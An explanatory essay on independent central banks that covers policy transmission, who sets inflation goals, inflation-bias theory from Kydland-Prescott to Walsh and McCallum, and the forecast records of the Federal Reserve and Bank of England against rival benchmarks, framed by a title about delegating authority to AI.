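# Judging independent central banks by their forecasts and inflation results, and what the precedent offers for delegating authority to AI

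## What independent central banks do and what records they leave

A central bank is a public institution that issues a country's money and sets a short-term interest rate, which influences most other interest rates in the economy. It uses that rate to affect inflation, the speed at which prices rise. In most rich democracies, unelected officials set the rate, and the law bars elected politicians from instructing them. Economists call this protection central bank independence. The officials work to a published inflation target, often 2% a year. They also publish forecasts, which anyone can later compare with what happened.

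Few other institutions have both as much unelected power and as long a numerical record of results as independent central banks. Their example therefore bears on whether experts insulated from politics deserve their authority, and on the newer question of whether, and on what terms, governments might delegate authority to AI systems. Judging the record fairly requires some knowledge of what central bank officials control and how quickly they can affect it.

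### How the policy rate reaches prices

Central banks' main tool is the policy rate. In Britain this is called Bank Rate, which the Bank of England describes on its *Monetary policy* page as the interest it pays on money that commercial banks and similar firms leave with it overnight. Households face mortgage and savings rates instead, which depend on where lenders expect the policy rate to go. A bank that lends for five years compares the return with what it could earn from a series of short loans over the same period. Central banks can therefore move mortgage rates by changing the policy rate or by changing expectations about it. They change expectations through forward guidance, which consists of public statements about where they expect to set interest rates.

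The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Introduction to the Monetary Policy Handbook* describes five ways interest rates affect prices. When rates rise, saving pays better and borrowing costs more, so households and firms put off purchases. People with existing debts have less left over each month. House prices grow more slowly, so homeowners feel poorer and can borrow less against their homes. The currency tends to strengthen, which makes imports cheaper. Firms that expect lower inflation raise prices by less. Businesses that sell less also hire fewer people, which reduces spending further.

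Interest rate changes take time to affect inflation. A firm is unlikely to abandon a large investment project that it has already started. Importers have fixed contracts and currency hedges, and in the New Zealand bank's main economic model an exchange rate change takes more than a year to pass fully through to the import and export sectors. In the same model, the effect of a rate change on inflation peaks up to two years later. The Bank of England estimates that the full effect takes 18 to 24 months. The actual lag probably varies. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found some evidence that the rate rises of the early 2020s worked faster than earlier ones.

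Today's rate decision can do little about this month's inflation, so officials have to aim at the inflation they expect in a year or two, which requires some kind of forecast.

Central banks also have limited power over a supply shock, an unexpected change in the cost or availability of goods, such as a jump in gas prices. When demand is too strong, a higher interest rate lowers inflation and cools an overheated economy. But a shock like that raises prices and lowers output, so raising rates to bring inflation down makes the loss of output worse. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy and food prices, the Bank of England's *How do higher interest rates help to lower inflation?* (2023) told the public that higher rates could not stop the shock itself and could only slow the further price rises that follow when businesses pass on their costs.

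### Who chooses the goal and who chooses the rate

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) divides independence into two parts. A central bank has goal independence when it can choose its own goals, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose how to reach a goal, even one set by somebody else. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither. New Zealand, Britain, the euro area and the United States all give their central banks instrument independence, but they differ in how much freedom the banks have to set the goal.

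Debelle and Fischer used New Zealand as their example of a central bank that is free to choose its instruments but not its goal. Before 1990 the finance minister had significant influence over interest rate decisions. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, in force from 1990, gave those decisions to the bank's governor and made price stability the main aim. This was based partly on the theory of inflation bias, which predicts extra inflation when policymakers are tempted to surprise the public with easy money. At first the minister and the governor agreed on a numerical target. Since the reforms of 2018, which a new Act carried forward in 2021, a committee has set the rate and the minister has issued the target in a document called the remit. The current remit took effect on 20 December 2023, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Framework*. It requires the committee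 to keep inflation between 1% and 3% over the medium term, with a focus on the 2% midpoint.

New Zealand's politicians have continued to use their power to set the central bank's goal. The 2018 reforms added maximum sustainable employment as a second objective, and amendments in 2023 removed it as a primary objective.

Britain followed the same pattern later. When Debelle and Fischer wrote, the Bank of England was still subordinate to the Treasury. It gained control of interest rates in 1997, and Parliament put the arrangement into law in the Bank of England Act 1998. Debelle's speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* marked the twentieth anniversary of the 1997 change. The government sets the 2% inflation target, and the Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate.

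The US Federal Reserve has more say over its goal. Congress created it in 1913, but during both world wars it served largely to finance the war effort. The legal scholar Lastra (2025), in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, dates its autonomy in monetary policy to the Treasury–Fed Accord of March 1951. By statute the Federal Reserve must pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but Congress set no numerical target for any of them. The Federal Open Market Committee, the group of officials who set the US policy rate, chose the 2% inflation target itself in January 2012 and reaffirmed it in January 2026 in the Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026). The committee declines to set a number for employment because, it says, nobody can measure the maximum level directly. It has a real share of goal independence because it also decides how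 to weigh employment against inflation when the two goals conflict.

The European Central Bank's legal basis is the Maastricht Treaty, which governments signed in 1992. The treaty made an independent national central bank a condition of joining the euro, and it bars governments and EU institutions from instructing the European Central Bank, which took over interest rates for the euro area in 1999. Price stability is the bank's primary objective under the treaty, but the bank's Governing Council sets the numerical target, currently 2% inflation over the medium term. The bank's aim is narrower than the Federal Reserve's, but its independence is harder to revoke because every member state must consent to a treaty change.

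These differences affect what a missed target means. The committees at the Reserve Bank of New Zealand and the Bank of England are accountable for meeting a target that a minister set. Those at the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank chose the targets by which the public now judges them, though a very different target would have been hard to reconcile with either bank's legal mandate.

### How a forecast enters a rate decision

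A central bank produces two kinds of forecasts. The bank's economists prepare staff forecasts for the officials who vote on interest rates. Those officials issue committee projections in their own name.

The Federal Reserve keeps its staff's forecast separate from its policymakers' forecasts. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) show that at the June 2026 meeting the staff presented one outlook, in which inflation slowed to about 2% in 2028. Almost all the policymakers submitted their own projections, each assuming the path of interest rates he or she thought appropriate. The Bank of England combines the two kinds of forecast. Its published forecast starts as a staff proposal, and the Bank now presents it as a "reasonable baseline" that a majority of the committee accepts. Until recently the Bank made a stronger claim of ownership, describing the forecast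 as the committee's "best collective judgement".

Bank of England staff build that forecast using statistical models for the first two quarters and a theory-based model of the whole economy for the rest of the three years it covers. They then adjust the results using their judgement. The forecast is conditional, meaning that it takes the future paths of some variables as given. These include energy prices and Bank Rate, whose paths the staff take from financial markets. The committee may not believe those paths, so the published forecast may differ from what its members think most likely.

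In New Zealand, a full quarterly interest rate decision takes eight working days. Staff present the data and the outlook on the first two days, then stay on as advisers for two days of discussion. The members independently record their provisional views twice before the staff leave, then debate among themselves and settle the rate on the morning they announce it. They test possible rates against the forecast. If inflation looks likely to settle above target once today's decision has had time to work, there is a case for a higher rate, and if below, for a lower one. The members also have to judge whether the forecast is believable and whether another path of rates would reach the target with less damage to jobs and output, so two members can accept the same forecast and vote differently.

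### Three records that people confuse

Independent central banks leave records of their forecasts, inflation results and decisions, and people arguing about central banks often switch between these records.

The forecast record consists of forecast errors, meaning the outcome minus the forecast. The inflation record is the gap between inflation and the target. Missing the target for one year is not automatically a breach, because targets usually apply over a "medium term" that nobody has defined exactly, and under New Zealand's remit the committee must discount disturbances that it expects to be temporary. The decision record concerns how good each interest rate decision was, given what the officials knew at the time.

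An invented case shows how far these can diverge. A bank with a 2% target has its policy rate at 3% and forecasts 2% inflation in eighteen months. Outside forecasters agree. Then a war that nobody foresaw closes a shipping route, energy prices double, and inflation turns out to be 6%, which is 4 percentage points above both the forecast and the target.

The 3% rate was the best decision available, even though the forecast error and the inflation result both look bad. Suppose that each extra point on the policy rate would have lowered inflation by half a point over those eighteen months. The bank would then have needed a rate of 11% to cancel the shock in advance. Without the war, that rate would have brought inflation of minus 2% and probably a deep recession, and nobody at the time had grounds for taking that risk.

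Luck can also make a bad decision look good. The same bank might overlook clear evidence of a wage boom that would have raised inflation to 4%, only for a chance fall in oil prices to bring it back to 2%. Its forecast would then be exactly right and inflation exactly on target, even though the bank had ignored the evidence. If the bank instead correctly predicts 6% inflation, with time to act, and does nothing, its forecasters deserve praise but its rate-setters do not.

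Once a war has doubled energy prices, the bank must then decide how hard to resist the wage and price rises that may follow, and it makes this decision knowing about the war. A committee can therefore be at fault for the second year of high inflation even if it was blameless for the first.

Central banks would rather be judged on their decisions. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand argues that a fair evaluation of a decision can use only the information the committee had at the time, and it keeps hindsight for broader lessons about the framework. Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, writes in his foreword to the Bank's forecast evaluation that the committee's job is to set good policy to meet the target, and that forecasts are a means to that end. The invented case suggests that they have a point, but the institutions being judged are recommending the record that is hardest for outsiders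 to check. Outsiders can calculate forecast errors and target misses from published figures, but to assess a decision they have to reconstruct what the officials knew and then estimate what a different rate would have done.

Central banks publish some of their records promptly. The Bank of England releases the minutes of each meeting along with the decision, and New Zealand began publishing its committee members' votes by name in May 2026, according to MPA's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand reforms Monetary Policy Committee Charter* (2026). The Bank of England releases full transcripts of its meetings, with the staff briefings, only after eight years. Open letters and hearings provide some explanation in the meantime.

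Forecast errors can still help in judging decisions when there are enough of them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand reasons that if officials respond properly to new information, their forecasts should not be persistently too high or too low and should compare well with those of other forecasters. A war may explain a single miss of 4 points, but a long run of misses in the same direction suggests that the forecasters were slow to learn something.

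Real episodes are messier than the invented one. Fed Agenda's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that the median projection among US policymakers for that year's inflation rose from 2.7% to 3.6% between March and June 2026. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy costs, much as in the example. But Federal Reserve staff also attributed the higher inflation to past tariff increases and to surging demand from building AI infrastructure, and neither of those came without warning. All the policymakers supported leaving the policy rate unchanged in June, though a few saw a case for raising it. By late October the rate stood between 3¾% and 4%, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Warsh (2026), acknowledged in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* that inflation had been above the committee's objective for close to six years. A run that long is hard to attribute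 to one unforeseeable event, but its length does not show which decisions along the way were bad.

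## Why economists argued for taking interest rates away from politicians

Central bank independence was supposed to prevent inflation from staying above target for years. The familiar argument is that a government that controls the central bank can order easy money before an election, enjoy a short boom and leave the public with higher prices afterwards. It can also make the bank finance its spending. Hendrickson (2026), in *Should Central Banks Be Independent?*, gives both reasons and notes that the current debate is largely a response to what many see as pressure from the Trump administration on the Federal Reserve to cut rates.

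The academic argument is that even a government that wants exactly what the public wants, and understands the economy perfectly, will produce too much inflation if it can choose the best policy afresh each time.

### Plans that stop being worth keeping

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, and the government announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but everyone knows that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

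Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance.

Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that is best today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, and people who foresee the change act on it. Kydland and Prescott, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this article, argued that the problem arises even when a policymaker considers the entire future. People decide where to build or what wage to accept based on what they expect the policymaker to do later. By the time the policymaker acts, those decisions are fixed, so the policymaker has no reason to consider how expectations of the policy influenced them. Milton Friedman had already argued that monetary policy should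 follow rules because officials know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to officials who know both.

### The temptation in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed Kydland and Prescott's inflation example into a fuller model. They wrote it in terms of unemployment, but a version with output is easier to follow. Its first equation describes output:

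y = yₙ + b(π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is output, and yₙ is its normal level, where it settles when inflation surprises nobody. π is inflation minus the target, and πᵉ is the value of π that people expected when they agreed on wages and prices. b is the extra output that each point of surprise inflation brings, and ε is a supply shock that averages zero over time.

The other equation gives the loss, the cost to society of missing its goals:

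L = ½[λ(y − yₙ − k)² + π²]

The weight λ measures how much society cares about output relative to inflation, and k is how far above normal it would like output to be. Barro and Gordon made k positive because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage some work that would be worth doing, so normal output is lower than society would choose.

People form their expectations, then the shock arrives, and then the policymaker sees it and picks the inflation rate. (The model leaves out interest rates and lets the policymaker choose inflation directly.) With πᵉ already fixed, the policymaker raises inflation until the gain from slightly more output equals the cost of slightly more inflation:

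π = [λb²πᵉ + λb(k − ε)] / (1 + λb²)

The public can work this out too. The only expectation that proves right on average comes from setting ε to zero and π equal to πᵉ, which gives πᵉ = λbk. Putting that back into the equations gives the outcome:

π = λbk − λbε / (1 + λb²)

y = yₙ + ε / (1 + λb²)

The term λbk is the inflation bias. The desire for extra output, k, appears in the inflation equation but drops out of the output equation, so it raises inflation without creating jobs.

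Suppose that λ = 1, b = 1 and k = 3, with no shock, and that people expect inflation to be on target. A policymaker who keeps inflation on target suffers a loss of 4.5, because output is 3 points lower than society would like. Letting inflation rise 1.5 points above target would raise output by 1.5 points and cut the loss to 2.25. But people who anticipate this will expect 1.5 points, and the policymaker will then do best by choosing 2.25. If they expect 2.25, the best choice becomes 2.625. The process settles at 3 points, where the policymaker gains nothing by raising inflation further. Output is then back to normal and the loss is 9, twice the loss with inflation on target. In a country with a 2% target, inflation would average 5%.

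A policymaker cannot solve the problem by holding inflation down for a year. If people expect 3 extra points of inflation and get none, output falls 3 points below normal and the loss rises to 18.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, pointed out that surprise inflation tempts governments because it reduces the real value of their debt, as well as because it creates jobs. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

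In the same article, Barro and Gordon considered whether concern for reputation could replace a rule. In the example above, breaking the promise gains 2.25 this year. If people respond by expecting 3 extra points of inflation next year, the loss that year is 9 instead of 4.5. A policymaker who cares at least half as much about next year as about this one would therefore keep the promise. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the gain from cheating and the penalty are the same size, but the penalty comes later, so reputation can sustain only a rule that allows some excess inflation. In both versions a patient policymaker does better, which is one reason to prefer officials with long terms to a government facing an election.

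### Changing the banker or changing the incentives

Handing the decision to an unelected official achieves nothing by itself in this model. An independent central banker with the same λ and k, and no more patience, would face the same temptation and deliver the same 3 points. Delegation only helps if it changes the decision-maker's preferences or incentives.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about output, relative to inflation, than society does. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker, in a sense unrelated to party politics. Carola Binder says in the Mercatus Center's *Carola Binder on Political Pressure and the Twin Deficits of Central Banking* that this makes central banks unpopular by design.

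A banker with a λ of one third would reduce the bias from 3 points to 1, but would also do less to protect output from shocks. For example, an energy shortage might lower output by 4 points if inflation did not respond. A policymaker with society's preferences would let inflation rise by 2 points, which would limit the fall in output to 2 points. The conservative banker would let inflation rise by only 1 point, so output would fall by 3.

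Rogoff showed that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Compared with a banker who shares society's λ, a slightly more conservative one lowers average inflation noticeably and responds to shocks almost as well, because society's λ already gives the best response and small departures from it do little harm. Compared with a banker who ignores output completely, one who cares about it a little responds noticeably better to shocks and brings back an inflation bias too small to matter much. The best λ therefore lies between the two. In this example it is one third if shocks have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and larger shocks would call for a banker who cares more about output.

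Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid the trade-off. The banker shares society's preferences but also faces a penalty of λbk (3 in the example) for each point of inflation. This exactly cancels the gain from a little surprise inflation when inflation is on target. Because the penalty per point is the same whether inflation is high or low, it lowers average inflation without changing the response to shocks.

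The table compares the arrangements in percentage points, with inflation measured from target and output from normal. The shock is the same energy shortage.

| Who chooses inflation | Average inflation | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker with society's preferences (λ = 1) | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Rogoff's conservative banker (λ = ⅓) | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Banker who ignores output (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
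| Banker under Walsh's penalty (λ = 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Walsh's solution requires whoever sets the penalty to know λ, b and k, and the banker to weigh output and inflation as society does. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, acknowledged that a banker with different preferences would need a more complicated contract, and that in more realistic models the terms might have to vary with economic conditions. A rule that dismisses the banker when inflation passes a critical level can have the same effect as a fine, and Walsh thought New Zealand's agreement with its governor matched the theory well.

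A government can also offset the bias by adjusting the inflation target it gives the central bank, an approach Svensson (1995) considered in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. In the example, a society that wants 2% inflation would tell its bank to aim for minus 1%. The bank would overshoot by 3 points and land on 2%. Svensson showed that this reproduces Walsh's contract as long as output shocks do not persist from one period to the next. A target looks easier to put into practice than a contract, though the bank would miss its official target on average.

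Walsh also gave a reason for not letting central banks choose their own goals. Rogoff's argument for appointing a conservative banker also applies to that banker, who would do better by handing policy to someone even more conservative. A banker free to set the standard for judging performance would end up choosing one that ignores unemployment, however much the public cares about it. The third row of the table shows this case, which has the deepest recession. Walsh's reasoning supports giving central banks instrument independence without goal independence, as Britain and New Zealand do.

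### Whether delegation only moves the problem

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts of this kind "merely relocate" the temptation, because the government that enforces the contract is the party that wanted surprise inflation in the first place. Once the public trusts the banker and expects inflation to be on target, the government can gain by waiving the penalty. In the example, the waiver would cut this year's loss from 4.5 to 2.25. If people foresee the waiver, expected inflation goes back to 3 points and the contract achieves nothing. McCallum repeated in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence* that the problem applies to the government and central bank taken together.

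Walsh replied that changing an institution is usually harder than changing a policy. A government may need a supermajority to amend the central bank's law, or may have to announce the change publicly. Driffill and Rotondi modelled such obstacles in *Delegation of Monetary Policy* and found that when a government would lose a lot by dismissing a central banker, more economies can sustain zero inflation than without delegation. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, looked to political institutions to explain why governments find the arrangement hard to rewrite. In the example, the contract survives a one-year temptation if breaking it would bring the government a loss of more than 2.25.

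McCallum seems right that the temptation moves, but where it moves also seems to matter, as the replies argue. Independence is then a matter of degree. The European Central Bank's treaty protects it more than an ordinary law that one parliament can amend would. But protections that make it hard to remove a good central banker also make it hard to remove a bad one, and Hendrickson regards this loss of accountability as the main drawback of independence.

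### Whether central bankers feel the temptation

The bias depends entirely on k. Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, doubted that central bankers behave as though k were positive. Blinder (1996), in *Central Banking in a Democracy*, recalled advising central banks to push total spending up to the economy's capacity "but not further", and said that central banks all over the world did this. Blinder (2006), in *Monetary Policy Today*, considered the debate about inflation bias to be over. By then, the standard loss function in research used normal output as its target, which amounts to setting k at zero.

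If Blinder is right, the bias disappears and the remedies can do harm. A conservative banker would deepen recessions after shocks for no benefit. A Walsh penalty of 3 per point, imposed on a banker with no urge to overstimulate the economy, would push average inflation 3 points below target.

But his account describes people who already run independent central banks, so it is weak evidence of what finance ministers would do with the same power. It could even support delegation, because a banker who weighs output as society does but aims only for its normal level would produce the results in the last row of the table without any contract. McCallum also made a similar objection, that nothing forces a central bank to give in to the temptation and that it can keep average inflation low while still responding to shocks.

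A milder form of the bias may survive even when k is zero. Blinder reports an argument by the economist Alex Cukierman that the bias returns if officials dislike high unemployment but do not equally dislike unusually low unemployment. Blinder is unsure why officials should dislike low unemployment, and asks whether Americans suffered any loss when unemployment fell to 3.9% in the late 1990s. McCallum later offered a different case for independence, which does not require anyone to want output above normal. He argued that monetary policy affects output sooner than it affects inflation, so an impatient policymaker sees the higher output from easy money before the higher inflation.

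None of this explains why a central banker would stay disciplined. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker (2020), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, complains that economists following Kydland and Prescott simply assume that somebody will stick to the rule. His own answer is that officials will pursue the goal the legislature set if they value the respect of the public and their peers more than short-term popularity or their next job. This works only where people are willing and able to give that respect, and where the goal is clear enough for them to see whether officials are meeting it.

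### What to measure

In this theory, the evidence on an independent central bank is its average inflation relative to target, over enough years for shocks to cancel out, and how inflation and output change after each shock. Average inflation alone can mislead, because the last two bankers in the table both average zero, but one lets a 4-point shock hit output in full while the other halves the effect. A single year of high inflation can also mislead, because the best banker in the table lets inflation rise 2 points above target after the energy shortage.

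Forecast accuracy plays no part in the model, because the banker sees the shock before acting and chooses inflation exactly. Real central bankers have to estimate shocks and act long before inflation responds, and a bank that misjudges a shock will respond badly. *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, a study of how to design central banks, notes that earlier design studies all treated inflation bias as the central problem. Walsh, and Debelle and Fischer, mentioned that specialists might also make better decisions, but did not develop the idea. The popular defence of independence, that experts understand the economy better than politicians do, therefore needs separate evidence, and central banks' forecasts are an obvious place to look.

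## How accurate central bank forecasts have been against rival forecasts

A forecast can miss badly because the forecasters did poor work or because nobody could have done better. Economists try to tell which is true by comparing the forecast with a benchmark, a rival forecast made at about the same time with the same information. The rival may come from private economists or from a rule as simple as assuming that inflation will stay where it is.

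### The tests on four invented years

Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation one year ahead for four years running, while the benchmark predicts 2% every time.

| Year | Bank's forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Bank's error | Benchmark forecast (%) | Benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

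The bank's forecasts were too low by 1 point on average, and this average error is called the bias. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the size of a typical miss. The squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.5, and the square root of that is 1.22 points. Squaring makes one miss of 2 points count as much as four misses of 1 point. The mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. Here the squared bias is 1 of the 1.5, so most of the mean squared error comes from forecasts that were too low on average.

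The benchmark's RMSE is 1.58 and the bank's is 1.22. The relative RMSE is therefore 1.29, meaning the benchmark's typical miss was 29% larger than the bank's.

Efficiency is a stricter standard. Kanngiesser and Willems (2024), in *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, define an efficient forecast as one that makes proper use of everything the forecaster knew. If it does, nothing known at the time can predict the error. The usual check is the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, which fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

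outcome = a + b × forecast

An efficient forecast gives a = 0 and b = 1. In the example a is 2.5 and b is 0.4, because the bank started too low and then exaggerated the rise. Correcting its forecasts accordingly would have given 2.9, 3.3, 3.7 and 4.1, and reduced the RMSE to 0.22. Nobody could have known the right correction in advance, and four years are too few to prove anything. But if the same correction would have helped for decades, the forecasters failed to learn from their errors and forecast worse than they should have, even if they comfortably beat their rival.

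A forecast of the most likely outcome can look biased even when it is correct, because the most likely outcome can differ from the average. The Bank of England publishes the single most likely outcome, and *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) reports that Federal Reserve staff typically see their own forecasts the same way. If inflation has a 70% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 5%, the most likely outcome is 2% but the average is 2.9%. A forecaster who correctly gives 2% as the most likely outcome every time will show a bias of 0.9 percentage points.

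Statistical offices revise GDP and wage figures for years, so a fair comparison gives a rival model only the data that existed on the day of the bank's forecast. The results also depend on which version of the outcome is used to judge the forecasts. The Bank of England normally uses figures from three years later. On that basis, its estimates since August 2021 of GDP growth in the year to the current quarter have an RMSE of 1.4 points. The RMSE is 0.5 against the first published figures, and the bias disappears. However, revisions slightly improved the score of the forecasts for one year ahead. Britain's consumer price inflation figures do not change after publication, so the inflation record does not have this problem.

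### Whether the Federal Reserve's staff knew more

The Federal Reserve waits five years to release its staff forecast (formerly the Greenbook, and the Tealbook since 2010), so commercial forecasters cannot copy it. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) used this secrecy to test what the staff knew about inflation, and concluded that they knew a considerable amount that commercial forecasters did not.

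The test goes back to a working paper. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, took staff forecasts from November 1965 to December 1991 and compared them with three commercial sources: the Blue Chip survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and a forecasting company called Data Resources. They were not asking who was more accurate overall. They wanted to know whether a commercial forecaster would have gained by seeing the staff's numbers, so they estimated this equation:

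commercial forecaster's error = α + β × (staff forecast − commercial forecast)

Suppose the commercial forecast is 4% and the staff forecast is 5%. Leaving α aside, a β of 0 would mean that inflation averages 4% in such cases and the staff forecast adds nothing. With a β of ½, inflation would average 4.5%, and the best forecast would be the average of the two. With a β of 1, it would average 5%, and the commercial forecast could be ignored. For horizons beyond the current quarter, the estimates of β were typically between 1 and 1.5, and almost all were significant at the 99% level. Romer and Romer found that the staff had an equally important advantage in forecasting output.

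Later research found a smaller advantage for the Federal Reserve's staff. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) extended the data to 2001 and compared the staff and the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast, the average inflation rate of the previous four quarters. Up to 1991, the mean squared error of the staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts was 38% of the naive forecast's, against 62% for the Survey. From 1992 to 2001, the figures were 76% and 118%, so the professionals did worse than the naive forecast. The staff's year-ahead growth forecasts did significantly worse than assuming average growth. The paper cites Tulip (2005), which also found that the staff's forecasts explained less of what happened.

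They then estimated how much weight to give each forecast in a combined prediction of year-ahead inflation. The weight on the staff forecast fell from a highly significant 1.57 to 0.28, which was not significantly different from zero. They concluded that the Federal Reserve had kept its lead only over a very short horizon.

Their error figures suggest a milder change. The square roots of those figures put the professionals' typical error on year-ahead inflation about 28% above the staff's in the first period and about 25% above it in the second. Both groups' errors shrank because inflation had become much less volatile, and the difference between them fell from roughly 0.4 percentage points to 0.2. A decade of data may be too short to detect a gap that small. Consistent with this, Gamber and Smith (2009) found in *Are the Fed's inflation forecasts still superior to the private sector's?*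 that the staff's errors were still significantly smaller, but that the gap had narrowed considerably since the mid-1980s, especially after 1994.

The Fed staff's lead disappears with more years of data. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the Blue Chip consensus for inflation over the next four quarters. The staff's mean squared error was 1.63 and the consensus's was 1.58, even though the staff often had a few extra days of information. The staff did better early on, but the consensus generally had smaller errors from the early 2000s. A simple average of the two forecasts had a lower error than either, at 1.54. The staff also made larger errors when inflation came in far above forecast. One in twenty staff forecasts was too low by at least 2.17 percentage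 points, compared with 1.60 for the consensus.

*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) compares central bank staff forecasts with the private consensus for 50 growth outcomes and finds that the staff's were less accurate. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) tracks ten-year averages of the errors in the staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts and finds long periods of bias, the direction of which changes over time.

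The staff's remaining lead is in estimating the current quarter. D'Agostino and Whelan plausibly attribute it to a large team's ability to follow details such as changes in state sales taxes or discounts on new cars. Such details help little in forecasting inflation a year ahead. The staff's earlier lead at that range may have come partly from knowing what the Federal Reserve intended to do. *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* supports this, since it finds that private forecasts would have added information to the staff's if private forecasters had known the future path of policy.

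### The Bank of England's ten-year record

The Bank of England's January 2026 evaluation covers the committee's projections, rather than staff forecasts, from February 2015 to August 2025. The table shows the RMSE for each of the four variables, in percentage points, for 2015–19 and 2022–25, leaving out the worst of the pandemic.

| Variable | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
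|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.1, then 0.2 | 0.6, then 3.7 | 0.6, then 4.9 | 0.5, then 4.8 |
| GDP growth | 0.3, then 1.3 | 0.5, then 1.5 | 0.6, then 2.8 | 0.8, then 2.7 |
| Wage growth | 0.5, then 1.1 | 0.9, then 3.1 | 1.2, then 3.4 | 1.1, then 2.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.2, then 0.2 | 0.6, then 0.7 | 0.9, then 0.7 | 1.1, then 0.5 |

The typical error in the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts grew sixfold. To find out how much of this increase was due to the Bank's own forecasting, its staff compared the forecasts with four benchmarks. The first is an autoregressive model, which predicts each variable only from its own recent values. The second is a vector autoregression, which uses patterns among 20 variables. The third is COMPASS, the Bank's theory-based model of the whole economy, which the staff ran without adding their judgement. The fourth is the average forecast of the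 outside forecasters the Bank surveys.

The next table shows each benchmark's RMSE for the whole decade, including the pandemic, divided by the Bank's. Numbers above 1 mean the Bank was more accurate. A dash marks a comparison the Bank did not make.

| Variable and benchmark | Current quarter | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: autoregressive model | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
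| Inflation: vector autoregression | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: autoregressive model | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: vector autoregression | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth: outside forecasters | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: autoregressive model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
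| Wage growth: vector autoregression | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Wage growth: COMPASS | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregressive model | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

No benchmark was clearly more accurate than the Bank on inflation. COMPASS was slightly more accurate two and three years ahead, but its results reflect some hindsight. The staff gave it only the data available at the time, but the version they tested dates from 2025 and includes a treatment of energy prices that they improved after the inflation surge. For forecasts a year or more ahead, COMPASS and the vector autoregression also started from the staff's own near-term estimates, so their scores partly reflect the Bank's work.

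The Bank's forecasts for the current quarter were much more accurate than rival forecasts. Two years ahead, its inflation forecasts were no better than those of a model that uses only past inflation. Because interest rates work slowly, the Bank's advantage was clearest over the period that policy can least affect. The same was largely true of forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff.

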